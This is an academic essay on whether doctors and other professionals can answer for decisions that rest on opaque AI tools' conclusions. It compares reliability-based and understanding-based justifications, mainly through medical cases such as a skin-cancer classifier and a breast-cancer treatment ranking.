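# Answering for decisions that rest on AI conclusions the professional cannot explain

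## What it means to answer for a decision

Doctors, judges, welfare officials and other professionals make decisions about other people, who may ask for the reasons. A patient may ask why the surgeon wants to operate, or a claimant why the office has stopped her benefit. Professional ethics, and in many settings the law, entitle them to an answer. Increasingly, these decisions rest partly on the conclusions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which read medical scans, estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again and sort applications for public services. Most of these systems learn from data. A developer supplies a large number of past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the system's conclusions fit those outcomes. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and often nobody can work it out from the numbers afterwards.

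An AI system is opaque when its user cannot follow how it gets from input to conclusion. People disagree about whether a professional who acts on an opaque system's conclusion can still answer for the decision. On the reliability view, good evidence that the tool is accurate is enough to justify acting on its conclusion, while on the understanding view the professional must grasp the reasons for the conclusion. Both sides use the words "responsibility", "explanation" and "understanding", each of which has several meanings.

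### An invented case

Suppose a clinic uses a tool that examines photographs of moles and other skin lesions for cancer. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of cancerous lesions, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of lesions that are not cancerous. Neither figure is the chance that a flagged lesion is cancerous. A patient comes in with a mole on his back. The doctor photographs it, the tool flags it, and she advises cutting it out and sending it to a laboratory. He asks why. She knows the two figures and roughly what sort of study produced them, but neither she nor the manufacturer can say what about this mole made the tool flag it.

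The case is invented but plausible. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a review article, describes an algorithm that Google developed in 2020 for skin conditions, including melanoma. It did as well as dermatologists and better than general practitioners or nurses. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, begin with a scene much like the one in the clinic. Their doctor passes on an AI recommendation of exploratory surgery, admits that she has no idea how the system works, and adds that it is at least as accurate as the best doctors. They expect the patient to find this unsettling, and they report that many ethicists think something has gone wrong. Whether anything has gone wrong, and what, depends on what the doctor owes the patient.

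### Responsibility, answerability and blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* begins by setting two of them aside. One is obligation, as in the claim that one country has a responsibility to assist another. The other is mere causation. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but she may well not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it. Philosophers argue instead about the relation a person must bear to an act before others may think worse of her for it, ask for her reasons or punish her.

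An act is attributable to a person when it expresses who she is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gary Watson held that such acts reveal a person's basic outlook on what matters. A doctor who hurries every patient out of the room shows something about herself, and a patient can think less of her for it without wanting to hear her side.

Answerability is being open to a fair demand to give one's reasons for a decision, whether or not one is to blame for it. T. M. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice*, explained it by contrasting two questions. We may ask someone "Why do you think you can treat me this way?", but it makes no sense to ask him in the same accusing tone why he is so tall, because his decision, unlike his height, depended on his own view of the reasons at the time. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, built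 a theory on this idea, in which being morally responsible for something means being open in principle to demands to justify it, even if nobody happens to be in a position to ask. The person need not have gone through her reasons consciously, or remember them, as long as she had such reasons and others can reasonably expect her to defend them. This matters for professionals because so much of their skill is habit. A dermatologist who removes a mole because it "looked wrong" owes an answer even if she never put her reasons into words.

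David Shoemaker disagrees with Smith about how many kinds of responsibility there are. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), the article to which Smith was replying, he argued for three, the third being accountability, or liability to sanction for flouting the basic demands of a relationship. One of his examples is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Her caring reflects something about her, but Shoemaker thinks it pointless to demand that she justify it. He concludes that some things are attributable without being answerable. Smith replies that the mother's care rests on their shared history, which gives her reasons of a kind, and that a woman who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel it. She concedes that she sees no way to settle the matter by examples. She has a better argument against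 treating accountability as a separate kind. Shoemaker contrasts a husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary with a husband who has affairs, and says that the wife holds them responsible in different senses. Smith answers that both men are responsible in the same sense, answerability, and that the husband who has affairs has done something much worse.

Who is right matters little for professional decisions. Advising a patient to have a mole cut out reflects a judgment about reasons on any of the theories, so the doctor is answerable for it. In Shoemaker's later work, as Talbert (2016) explains in a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, an answerable person must be able to say why she did something *instead of* not doing it, which requires her to see what counted in favour of the alternative. When the patient asks "why?", then, the doctor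 has to explain why she advised cutting the mole out rather than watching it for three months, and the tool's flag is at most part of that explanation.

On Smith's account, the doctor is answerable for her decision to act on the flag, because that decision reflects her judgment. The flag itself does not reflect her judgment, any more than a thermometer reading does. She therefore has to defend relying on the tool for this patient and this purpose, but she need not defend its classification as though she had made it.

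A person can owe an answer for an act without deserving blame for it, as one of Scanlon's cases shows. A man stamps hard on his friend's foot because he reasonably mistakes a toy spider on the friend's boot for a real one and thinks he is saving his friend's life. The friend is entitled to ask what he was doing, but has nothing left to resent once the man explains. In a companion case, the man stamps because an enemy is holding his child hostage and has ordered him to. Scanlon writes that such an act is "still fully yours", though the will behind it is not blameworthy.

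Suppose the laboratory finds the mole harmless. The patient has a scar and can fairly ask why the mole was removed. If the doctor had good grounds for trusting the tool and told him what he needed to know, she can reply much as the man with the spider did. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies Smith's notion to people in charge of AI systems, says that the person in charge first owes an answer, and is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is not her fault.

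In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) now thinks that blame is too broad a starting point because it covers too many different reactions. He instead asks which moral consequence is in question, and then what must be true of a person for that consequence to be appropriate. This approach also works well for opaque tools. Whether a doctor must understand the tool may depend on whether the consequence is a patient's request for reasons or the loss of the doctor's licence.

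### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of how or why something came about. A justification is the set of reasons that show a decision to be right or reasonable. People use "why" to ask for either, which causes a lot of confusion. If a judge refused bail because he was in a bad temper, his temper explains the refusal but does not justify it.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out, however, that doctors prescribed aspirin and statins without understanding how the drugs helped, and justified the prescriptions by the benefits shown in clinical trials. The article claims that how a treatment will affect patients' well-being and autonomy matters most to them, and that how it produces the effect matters less. If so, the doctor in the clinic may be able to justify the surgery without being able to explain the flag. The article also presents the contrary argument of the philosophers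 Bjerring and Busch that a clinician who cannot understand why a system reached its conclusion cannot pass the reason on, so the patient cannot make an informed choice. The aspirin example shows that doctors can justify a treatment without knowing its mechanism, but it leaves open whether a patient deciding about surgery on his back needs to hear something about his own mole.

Philosophers also distinguish the reasons a person acted on (motivating reasons) from the reasons that made the act right (normative reasons). The two usually coincide in a good decision and can differ in a bad one. Suppose the doctor advises surgery because the clinic earns a fee for each mole removed. The tool's flag may still be a good reason to remove the mole, but it was not her reason. An honest answer has to report the reasons she acted on, and a satisfactory answer also requires that those reasons support what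 she did.

Opaque tools can lead professionals to give reasons they did not act on. A doctor who advised surgery only because the AI flagged a photograph can look at it again afterwards, notice a slightly uneven border and give that to the patient as her reason. The border may count in favour of surgery, but her answer is false because the border was not why she advised it.

### Why a system can be opaque

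Lim and colleagues borrow a list of three sources of opacity from the scholar Jenna Burrell. First, the people who run a system may conceal how it works, usually to protect a commercial interest. Second, understanding the system may take training that the user lacks. Third, machine learning adjusts huge numbers of quantities at once, which may not match the kind of reasoning that people can follow. A court order or a contract can end concealment, and teaching can make up for missing skill, but neither removes the mismatch, which engineers face too. A single tool can have all three problems, so a professional who says "nobody can explain it" may be presenting a trade secret as something impossible to explain.

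Developers have two main ways around the mismatch. They can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can see from its structure how it reaches a conclusion. Or they can keep the complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a second procedure produces after the model has reached its conclusion. That procedure might fit a simple equation that approximates the model's behaviour on cases close to the one in hand. Such approximations vary in how closely they match the model, and Lim and colleagues count a system as transparent only when the match is very close. They accept that a close enough match may not be available for the models most worth using, and leave the question open.

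Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a further problem. They learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. If a doctor asks one why it suspects melanoma, it will give reasons in fluent clinical language. But it generates those reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they aren't guaranteed to describe the computation behind its conclusion. They can make medical sense and still misdescribe that computation. A doctor using a skin-cancer tool that gives no reasons at least knows that she has no explanation.

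A colleague's stated reasons are not a perfect record of her thinking either, but unlike a machine, she can take responsibility for them. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued that people reach many moral judgments by quick intuition and make up the supporting arguments afterwards. Smith replies that a quick reaction may still reflect a judgment about reasons, so it makes sense to ask the person to defend it, though she allows that the evidence does not yet settle the matter.

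### What there is to understand

When people ask whether a professional understands an AI tool, they may have any of three objects in mind.

One is how the tool works in general: what data it learned from, what its developers built it to detect, and how they tested it and on whom. The doctor in the clinic can know a fair amount of this, and a short course could teach her more.

Another question is why the tool gave this output for this case. The professional doesn't know, and an engineer who knew everything about the tool's design might not know either. Lim and colleagues show how such knowledge can help, using the example of a doctor who favours one treatment when a transparent model recommends another. She finds that the recommendation rests partly on the patient's ethnicity, reads further and learns that the ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes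 her mind. In a different case, they add, she might see that the model relied on a mistaken link and overrule it. With an opaque system, she could have deferred and got the same good result in the first case, but she would have learned nothing from it, and she could not have seen the mistake in the second.

The remaining thing to explain is why the decision suits this person. That depends on his medical history, his fears, how he weighs a scar against a wait, and whether the tool's record applies to people like him. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train Google's skin algorithm came from people with the darkest skin type, as did only 1 of the 4,146 used to validate it, that is, to test its conclusions against known outcomes. A doctor could know how that algorithm works and state its overall accuracy correctly, and still have almost nothing to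 say to a patient with very dark skin about why she trusts it for him.

A doctor who prescribes a statin may have only a vague understanding of its chemistry but know clearly why this patient should take it. A professional can therefore lack one kind of understanding and still have others, so anyone who argues that she must "understand" has to specify which kind.

### To whom professionals answer

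People who are responsible for a decision are responsible to someone. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that a person is "responsible to others for something", and studies of public administration make the same point. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) uses a model from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor gives an account to a forum and consequences may follow. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) defines answerability as the capacity and willingness to reveal the reasons for a decision to a chosen counterpart, who may be the community as a whole. Someone can have one of these without the other. The doctor in the clinic would gladly tell her patient why the tool flagged his mole, but she can't, whereas a manufacturer protecting a trade secret is able to explain but unwilling to.

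Professionals commonly face four such forums. The affected person wants reasons he can use to consent, refuse, or contest what has happened to him. A reviewer, such as a senior colleague or an appeals officer, wants to know whether the decision was right and may have the power to change it. A professional body asks whether the conduct met the profession's standards, and can restrict or end a career. A court asks whether the professional broke a legal duty, and applies its own rules of evidence. Smith notes that liability to legal punishment may carry conditions that moral responsibility does not. A decision about a single mole could come before all four forums. The doctor's reasons should be the same each time, but a tribunal would expect more than the sentence that satisfies an anxious patient, including validation studies that would be of little use to the patient.

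Three of the four also encounter the decision months or years later and have to rely on written records. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* calls it "unwitting opacity" when the people who build and use a system do not think to record the relevant facts. If the clinic did not record which version of the tool flagged the mole, or what the doctor thought of the mole before she saw the flag, a reviewer cannot reconstruct the decision, even though nobody has hidden anything.

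## Justifying a decision by the tool's track record

The doctor in the skin clinic knows how often the tool has been right about other people's moles, though she cannot explain why it flagged her patient's. Supporters of the reliability view think this track record can be enough to justify her decision. They draw on process reliabilism, a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, according to which a belief is justified if the process behind it mostly produces true beliefs. Few people can explain how their eyes and brain let them see an approaching bus, but they are still justified in believing it is coming because eyesight in good light is usually right. The same belief based on a horoscope would be unjustified even if it were true, because horoscopes are not a reliable way to predict buses.

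### From eyesight to AI tools

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this theory to computer simulations, whose calculations are too complex for anyone to follow, and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medical AI. In their example, staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by an opaque system, dose-AI, because the system is right most of the time.

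They also quote a formal version. Let T mean that the next set of results is trustworthy, R that a reliable process produced the results so far, and L that an unreliable process produced them and got them right by luck. Then

$$P(T \mid R) > P(T \mid L)$$

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, requires a tool's outputs to be true most of the time, both in the cases it has already handled and across a suitable range of cases it could handle. Past results alone are not enough, because a coin could classify ten moles correctly by chance and nobody should trust it with the eleventh. But this standard is too loose for medicine because it sets no specific minimum accuracy. A tool that is right 60% of the time does better than a coin, but that is a poor reason to operate. Even high overall accuracy can mislead. If one mole in twenty is cancerous, a tool that clears every mole is right 95% of the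 time and misses every cancer. The doctor therefore needs to know how often the tool misses cancers and how often it flags harmless moles.

According to the simplest form of process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. Suppose the doctor had downloaded the tool on a whim and it happened to be highly reliable. Her belief about the mole would count as justified, but she could give the patient no reason for trusting the tool. To answer for her decision, she needs evidence of the tool's reliability that she can show him when he asks.

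### Evidence that a tool is reliable

Durán and Jongsma take over four "reliability indicators" from Durán and Formanek:

- Verification and validation. Developers verify a system by comparing its output with solutions already known to be correct, and validate it by comparing its output with real data, such as laboratory results for moles.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that are only a product of how someone built the model. For the mole tool, this could mean changing the camera or the lighting to see whether the flags change.
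- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Durán's example of a failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses of radiation. Competent programmers now avoid its mistakes.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgment of the specialists who design, assess and use the system.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) add in *Response to our reviewers* that the list is open and that the indicators give degrees of trust. They are less clear about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism does not require it, but in one passage of the original article they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Their main argument against depending on transparency is that it leads to a regress. If a second algorithm draws a heat map of the parts of the photograph that mattered to the first, the doctor needs a reason to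 believe the map, and the second algorithm may be opaque too. This is a good argument against taking post-hoc explanations on faith, but it is much weaker against a model simple enough for a person to read directly.

Durán does not think accuracy alone justifies believing a system's conclusions. He discusses a system that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using over 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. This score is the chance that the system ranks a random photograph from the "criminal" group above a random one from the other group, though Durán takes it to mean that the system classified about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the system, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests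 that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still thinks that nobody is justified in believing someone a criminal on this basis. What counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the system has no connection with accepted knowledge about either.

This example is awkward for a reliabilist. If the system would be right about 95% of new faces, process reliabilism seems to justify believing it even without a theory. Durán's best reply is probably that a link to established science is evidence about new cases, because a pattern that fits nothing else we know is more likely to be an accident of one collection of photographs. He does doubt that the system would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set. On this reading, the doctor needs some idea of why a tool of this kind could work, but not of how it classified this mole. She has some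 idea why, since dermatologists also diagnose skin cancer partly by looking.

### From believing the tool to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma claim only that a tool's reliability justifies a doctor in *believing* its result. They consider this justified belief necessary but not sufficient for acting on the result. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Doctors who all believe the algorithm and put safety first would still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill.

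*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes a bolder position, the Validation View, which Holm himself does not hold. On this view, a clinician is justified in using an opaque device's output in decisions if the device has passed the standards used to evaluate the safety and reliability of medical drugs and devices. The defenders Holm quotes want rigorous testing in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately. A clinician can also use an output without obeying it. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a system's reliability gives its user defeasible reasons, which other evidence can override, to bring its outputs into deliberation and action.

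### The argument from aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London gave the most influential argument for relying on validation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the subject and identified him as the leading reliabilist. London argued in 2019 that medicine is a less complete science than structural engineering, so nobody should expect doctors always to explain why a treatment works. He too cites aspirin, as well as lithium, which doctors have prescribed as a mood stabiliser for decades although researchers still cannot explain how it works.

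London adds that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A surgeon of that period could have explained the operation clearly to her patient, but the explanation would have been wrong. London concludes that careful testing is often a better guide than theory, and that choosing a less accurate tool because doctors can explain it puts patients' health at risk. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument for holding AI models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

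London also answers his opponents' favourite example, a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a protective factor because hospitals had given patients with asthma aggressive intensive care and they had survived. Critics say that doctors need to see inside a model to catch such errors. London replies that the model estimated the risk of death *given standard care*, and that it is a mistake to expect it to show who would be in danger without that care. A good record at one task is therefore no evidence about another. But somebody still has to notice that the tasks differ, which is easier when the model's workings are visible.

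Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that good care requires explanation, and thinks the comparison between opaque tools and lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it works but knows why she chose it. Her patient has unstable moods, and she can look up the age and sex of the people in the trials and how many of them improved. A doctor with an opaque tool may get a probability of success and little else. Even if she knows that the patient's age and ethnicity were among the tool's inputs, she cannot tell whether either affected the result.

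Chan considers the response that, once the tool has suggested a treatment, the doctor can look up the trials of that treatment herself. He accepts this use of the AI, which he calls using it as a "co-pilot", because she can confirm the suggestion independently, much as a writer checks a spellchecker's correction. He objects to the remaining cases, in which the AI recommends a treatment that no published trial has shown to work for the patient's condition. He points out that these are also the cases that make opaque AI attractive, since it can find options no human doctor would.

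Chan has found a gap in the analogy. Lithium shows that a doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing its mechanism, but not that she may prescribe it without knowing why it suits this patient. This gap matters a great deal when a system puts together a novel treatment from scattered data and nobody has tested that treatment on similar patients. It matters less for the mole tool, because the doctor knows why she used it, who took part in the validation study and how often the tool was right. Chan allows the doctor who prescribes lithium much the same information. Blackman and Veerapen similarly say that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in a tool's training data just as she would with the people in a trial. Chan says that the support for an AI's stated probability would itself be opaque, but anyone can read a study that compares the tool's flags with laboratory results.

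### Guidelines and unexplained illness

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that none of the arguments so far shows that clinical AI must be explainable, provided a clinician makes the decision. They reject the common comparison with MRI scanners because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They offer three other comparisons.

Relying on an AI tool's unexplained conclusions can be compared to using clinical practice guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat a given condition. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors still weigh them alongside everything else they know. This shows that medicine tolerates weak evidence, but not that it tolerates recommendations without reasons, because a doctor who doubts a guideline can ask the experts why they recommended it.

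The other two comparisons are with idiopathic illness, which has no known cause, and diagnosis by exclusion, which is what remains after a doctor has ruled out the alternatives. Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Patients with such diagnoses consent to treatment, so Blackman and Veerapen ask why a diagnosis from an opaque tool should be any worse. One answer is that an unexplained illness differs from an unexplained diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion may not know what is causing the pain, but she can list the conditions she tested for and say what each test found. The doctor with the flagged mole may know a lot about melanoma, but she cannot say why the tool put this mole in that category.

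Blackman and Veerapen's argument about treatment recommendations is stronger. A clinician who has other information about which treatment to choose can give the patient her own rationale, with the AI's output as one part of it. Without that information, she could not judge an explanation from the AI anyway and would have to rely on its track record. This overlooks clinicians who know too little to choose a treatment unaided but enough to recognise a bad reason. However, Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, so such clinicians may be less common than one would hope.

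They also argue mathematically that requiring explanations can never improve performance. If *E* is the set of explainable algorithms for a task and *A* is the set of all algorithms for it, then *E* is part of *A*, and so

$$\max_{f \in E} \text{performance}(f) \le \max_{f \in A} \text{performance}(f)$$

This is true, but the loss it proves may be zero. It also compares the best possible algorithms, while a hospital has to choose among the ones on sale.

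### The doctor's answer

On the reliability view, the doctor in the clinic might tell her patient this:

"I advised removing the mole because a tool flagged it, and I have good evidence of how accurate that tool is. Researchers tested it on moles that a laboratory had already examined, from people with skin like yours. It flagged nine out of ten of the cancers and cleared nine out of ten of the harmless moles. Yours may well be harmless, as those figures don't mean there's a 90% chance that it's cancer. Neither I nor anyone else can tell you what the tool picked up in your photograph. But removing a harmless mole would leave you with a small scar, while leaving a melanoma could kill you, so I'd rather not wait. If you'd prefer to, we can talk about that."

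This is a real answer because she gives the reason she acted on and explains why she prefers surgery to watching the mole for three months, without pretending that she saw something in the photograph. He can also challenge it by asking who ran the study or whether she would have done better by eye.

If she cannot answer those questions, the speech is hollow. It also depends on the facts, however well she speaks. If the study included almost nobody with his skin type, for instance, the sentence about people like him is false. A doctor who said only "it's very accurate", like the one in Lim and colleagues' scene, would have told him about the tool but not the reasons for surgery.

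### Taking the validation on trust

Most doctors will not have examined the validation study in detail, and few could repeat it. The doctor is then relying on someone else's word that the tool works, so she seems to have replaced one thing she cannot check with another.

Prince and Savulescu (2025), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, reply that modern medicine depends on this division of labour. They cite the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, who says that a doctor probably doesn't know about the trials that persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug, but that knowing of the approval is enough to justify recommending it. They also report the counterargument that a technician or researcher can usually explain a machine that a doctor cannot, whereas nobody can explain an opaque model. That is a fair point about the flag, but not about the validation,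 which can be fully explained by whoever designed the study, chose the patients and counted the errors.

Cohen's argument works only if the approving body has examined the tool properly, and with AI it may not have. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* reports that Google launched its skin app, DermAssist, in Europe under a form of self-certification, without approval in the United States. A doctor who relies on self-certification is relying on the manufacturer's opinion of its own product. Clinics have also adopted AI that selects embryos for in vitro fertilisation, although no randomised trial had compared it with selection by embryologists. Durán and Jongsma expect more of doctors than trust in an approval, however thorough. In their reply to critics, they say that a physician must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality.

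### One drug, many conclusions

When a drug trial shows that lithium steadies people's moods, later patients take the same lithium that the trial tested. An AI tool that assesses photographs of moles produces a new conclusion for each photograph, and no study has tested its conclusion about a new patient's mole.

A supporter of validation can reply that drugs are the wrong comparison. A blood test also gives a new result for each patient, and laboratories validate the procedure, not each result in advance. But the blood test is only partly comparable, because a chemist knows which substance her test responds to, while an opaque tool may respond to different things in different photographs. Suppose the moles that worried dermatologists in the training data often had pen marks beside them, and the tool learned to flag pen marks. It would do well in any study that used similar photographs and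 fail in a clinic where moles aren't marked. Robustness analysis could catch this if someone thought to test for pen marks.

Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who says that drug trials transfer to new settings better than AI trials do. The critic describes a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Durán likewise reports that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best judgment. Disagreeing with local doctors is not proof of error, but it is a reason to check. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the quality of the algorithm and its data, and that an explainable tool can suffer from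 them too. They are right, so the doctor needs evidence from clinics like hers. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* goes further and recommends testing the AI together with the people who use it, since the result depends on both. It concedes that these trials are hard to run, partly because the software changes so quickly. After an update, a clinic's tool may differ from the one the researchers tested.

### "Usually right" and this patient

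The patient may accept all this and still feel that the doctor has not talked about *him*. She could have told anyone whose mole the tool had flagged that it is usually right.

This complaint is partly mistaken. The flag is evidence about his mole in particular, because the tool produced it from his photograph and would have cleared most harmless moles. A statistic about men his age, by contrast, would be the same whatever his back looked like. The doctor has this evidence even though she cannot say which feature of the mole led the tool to flag it.

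Whether he needs to know the feature depends on what he has to decide. Prince and Savulescu imagine a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. An opaque AI recommends a treatment with a 70% chance of substantially reducing the pain, but nobody can explain why it works. Her doctor prefers a treatment that has an explanation and a 50% chance of the same result. The doctor tells her all this and lets her choose. After ten years she might most want an explanation, or she might just want the pain to stop, and she has the information she needs to decide in either case.

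Holm borrows a harder case from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque AI ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The clinician can tell her the side effects and say that the system is very accurate, but cannot explain why it rates this operation above the alternatives. Holm accepts that the clinician has good reason to think the AI is right, but he denies that this is enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

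Better validation would help somewhat. If a trial had taken women for whom the system recommended this operation and compared those who had it with those who chose a smaller one, the clinician could say how many more survived. That would give the woman a reason to prefer one operation, which she could weigh against what she stands to lose. A single figure for the system's overall accuracy would not let her do this. Even with the trial results, the clinician could not tell her what about *her* cancer calls for so drastic an operation.

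## Justifying a decision by reasons one understands

Supporters of the understanding view think a doctor owes the woman with breast cancer more than a good record and a survival figure. Some argue from what it means to answer for a decision, and others from good care, shared decisions, the duties of public institutions or the nature of moral knowledge. These arguments require different kinds of understanding, which may be one reason the debate has not settled. Blackman and Veerapen sorted their 34 papers by their position on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend over the six years the papers covered.

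### Reasons of one's own

The simplest argument follows from the definition of answerability. To answer for a decision, a professional must give her own reasons for it. If all she has is a verdict from a system she cannot follow, she can repeat the verdict but cannot give reasons for it, so she cannot answer for acting on it.

The best reply is that relying on a good source is itself a reason, and one the professional can give as her own. Suppose a woman backs out of buying a house because her solicitor advises against it. She can explain her decision by saying that the solicitor is qualified, has read the documents and gains nothing either way. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* also discusses clients who defer to a solicitor, but draws a different lesson. Clients may not ask for every factor behind the advice, but the solicitor is prepared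 to explain and justify it if they do, whereas nobody can do that for an opaque tool's output.

This is a real difference, but the client had a reason of her own before she asked the solicitor anything. If she comes to doubt the advice, she can test it by asking the solicitor to explain it. A doctor who doubts a flag has to test it by other means, such as examining the mole again or asking a colleague.

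Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and claim that people have a right to a justification of an automated decision, not to an explanation of it. They compare this with appeals in American federal courts. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may favor the police, but the appeal judge assesses whether the reasons in his written opinion are sound, not what actually motivated him. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

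The comparison with appeal judges supports the argument less than its proponents want. An appeal judge can ignore a trial judge's motives because she can examine his written reasons. An opaque AI tool gives no written reasons, so the professional has to supply them. If she advises surgery and finds a good reason only afterwards, that reason is not why she advised it.

Holm holds clinicians responsible for the evidence they bring to a patient's care. To answer for relying on an AI's output, they have to fit it into a fuller picture of the patient and defend its relevance and quality. Holm takes this to favour explanations of the output. But a doctor can defend the relevance of an AI tool's warning about a mole by knowing how researchers tested the tool and on whom, so the argument from answerability doesn't show that she also needs to know why the tool flagged that particular mole.

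### Care that works and respects the patient

Besides objecting to the comparison with lithium, Chan argues from what he calls the Core Claim, that to treat patients effectively and with respect for their dignity and autonomy, doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. He takes the values of effective treatment, dignity and autonomy from the American Medical Association's code of ethics. A doctor who lets an opaque system choose the diagnosis or treatment cannot explain the choice, so Chan concludes that doctors should not ordinarily use such systems this way.

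Chan supports the Core Claim partly by the effects of explaining decisions to patients. Some patients refuse to believe bad news because they lack information, and an explanation can remove the doubt before it delays treatment. Others give up a treatment because of its side effects, and Chan cites evidence that patients are more likely to keep to a treatment when the doctor has answered all their questions. He also thinks an informative answer treats the patient as a partner. He quotes a survivor of a stem cell transplant who felt, when doctors did not provide information, that they "were deliberately hiding things from us". Explanation also supports autonomy, because a patient choosing between treatments needs to know why the doctor favours one.

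Much of this concerns how a treatment works, not how an AI came to recommend it. A doctor can tell a patient how chemotherapy attacks a tumour, why it will make him sick and what to take for the nausea, without knowing why a system ranked it first. Effectiveness can also favour the opaque tool, if it finds cancers that doctors miss. One of Chan's sources reports that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits she doesn't know and promises to find out than in one who brushes the question aside. Honesty therefore seems to earn some of the trust that Chan attributes to explanation, although a doctor with an opaque tool can't promise to find out why it flagged a mole.

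Chan allows two exceptions. The first is using the AI as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions the doctor checks. If she still disagrees with the AI after consulting a colleague, Chan thinks she may follow her own judgment, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let him decide. The second is for patients whose illness doctors cannot explain or whose treatments have failed, because they have little to lose from an unexplained recommendation. They must give informed consent, under conditions like those for experimental therapies.

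This second exception weakens the Core Claim. If a large enough benefit can make up for a missing explanation, then explanation is one good among others, and it is hard to see why only desperate patients may make that trade. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, found several authors who would extend the exception. Some argue that a lack of alternatives can justify a lack of explainability. Kempt and colleagues would let regions with few specialists adapt their standards of explainability until access to experts is more equal. On this reasoning, the skin clinic's tool might be acceptable three hours from the nearest dermatologist but harder to defend next door to one.

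### Deciding together

The case of the woman with breast cancer comes from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, where it illustrates a conflict between two duties. If a doctor knows of a source that is more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is, she should, other things being equal, defer to it, as a general practitioner defers to a specialist's reading of a scan. Bjerring and Busch assume that some AI systems will become such sources. But a doctor should also make decisions together with her patient, based on shared information. If she follows an opaque system, she cannot give the patient the reasons for its verdict, which they need in order to decide together.

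In a related case, a network trained on millions of patients' records gives a woman called Mary a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. She asks why *her* risk is so high. The doctor can say only that the system is very accurate and has compared her with many people like her. In the treatment case, Mary would strongly prefer a different treatment, perhaps hormones, and wants to know why the system gave it such a low chance of success.

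Bjerring and Busch expect the objection that medicine is full of things doctors can't explain. Like Chan, they answer that a doctor can still describe the trials of an unexplained drug. But the doctor may have nothing sensible to tell Mary about the network's estimate, which might depend on a mixture of her education, distance from work, coffee drinking, hair colour and holidays in Italy. They also worry that if the doctor understands the system no better than the patient does, the patient will come to see the system as the expert instead of the doctor.

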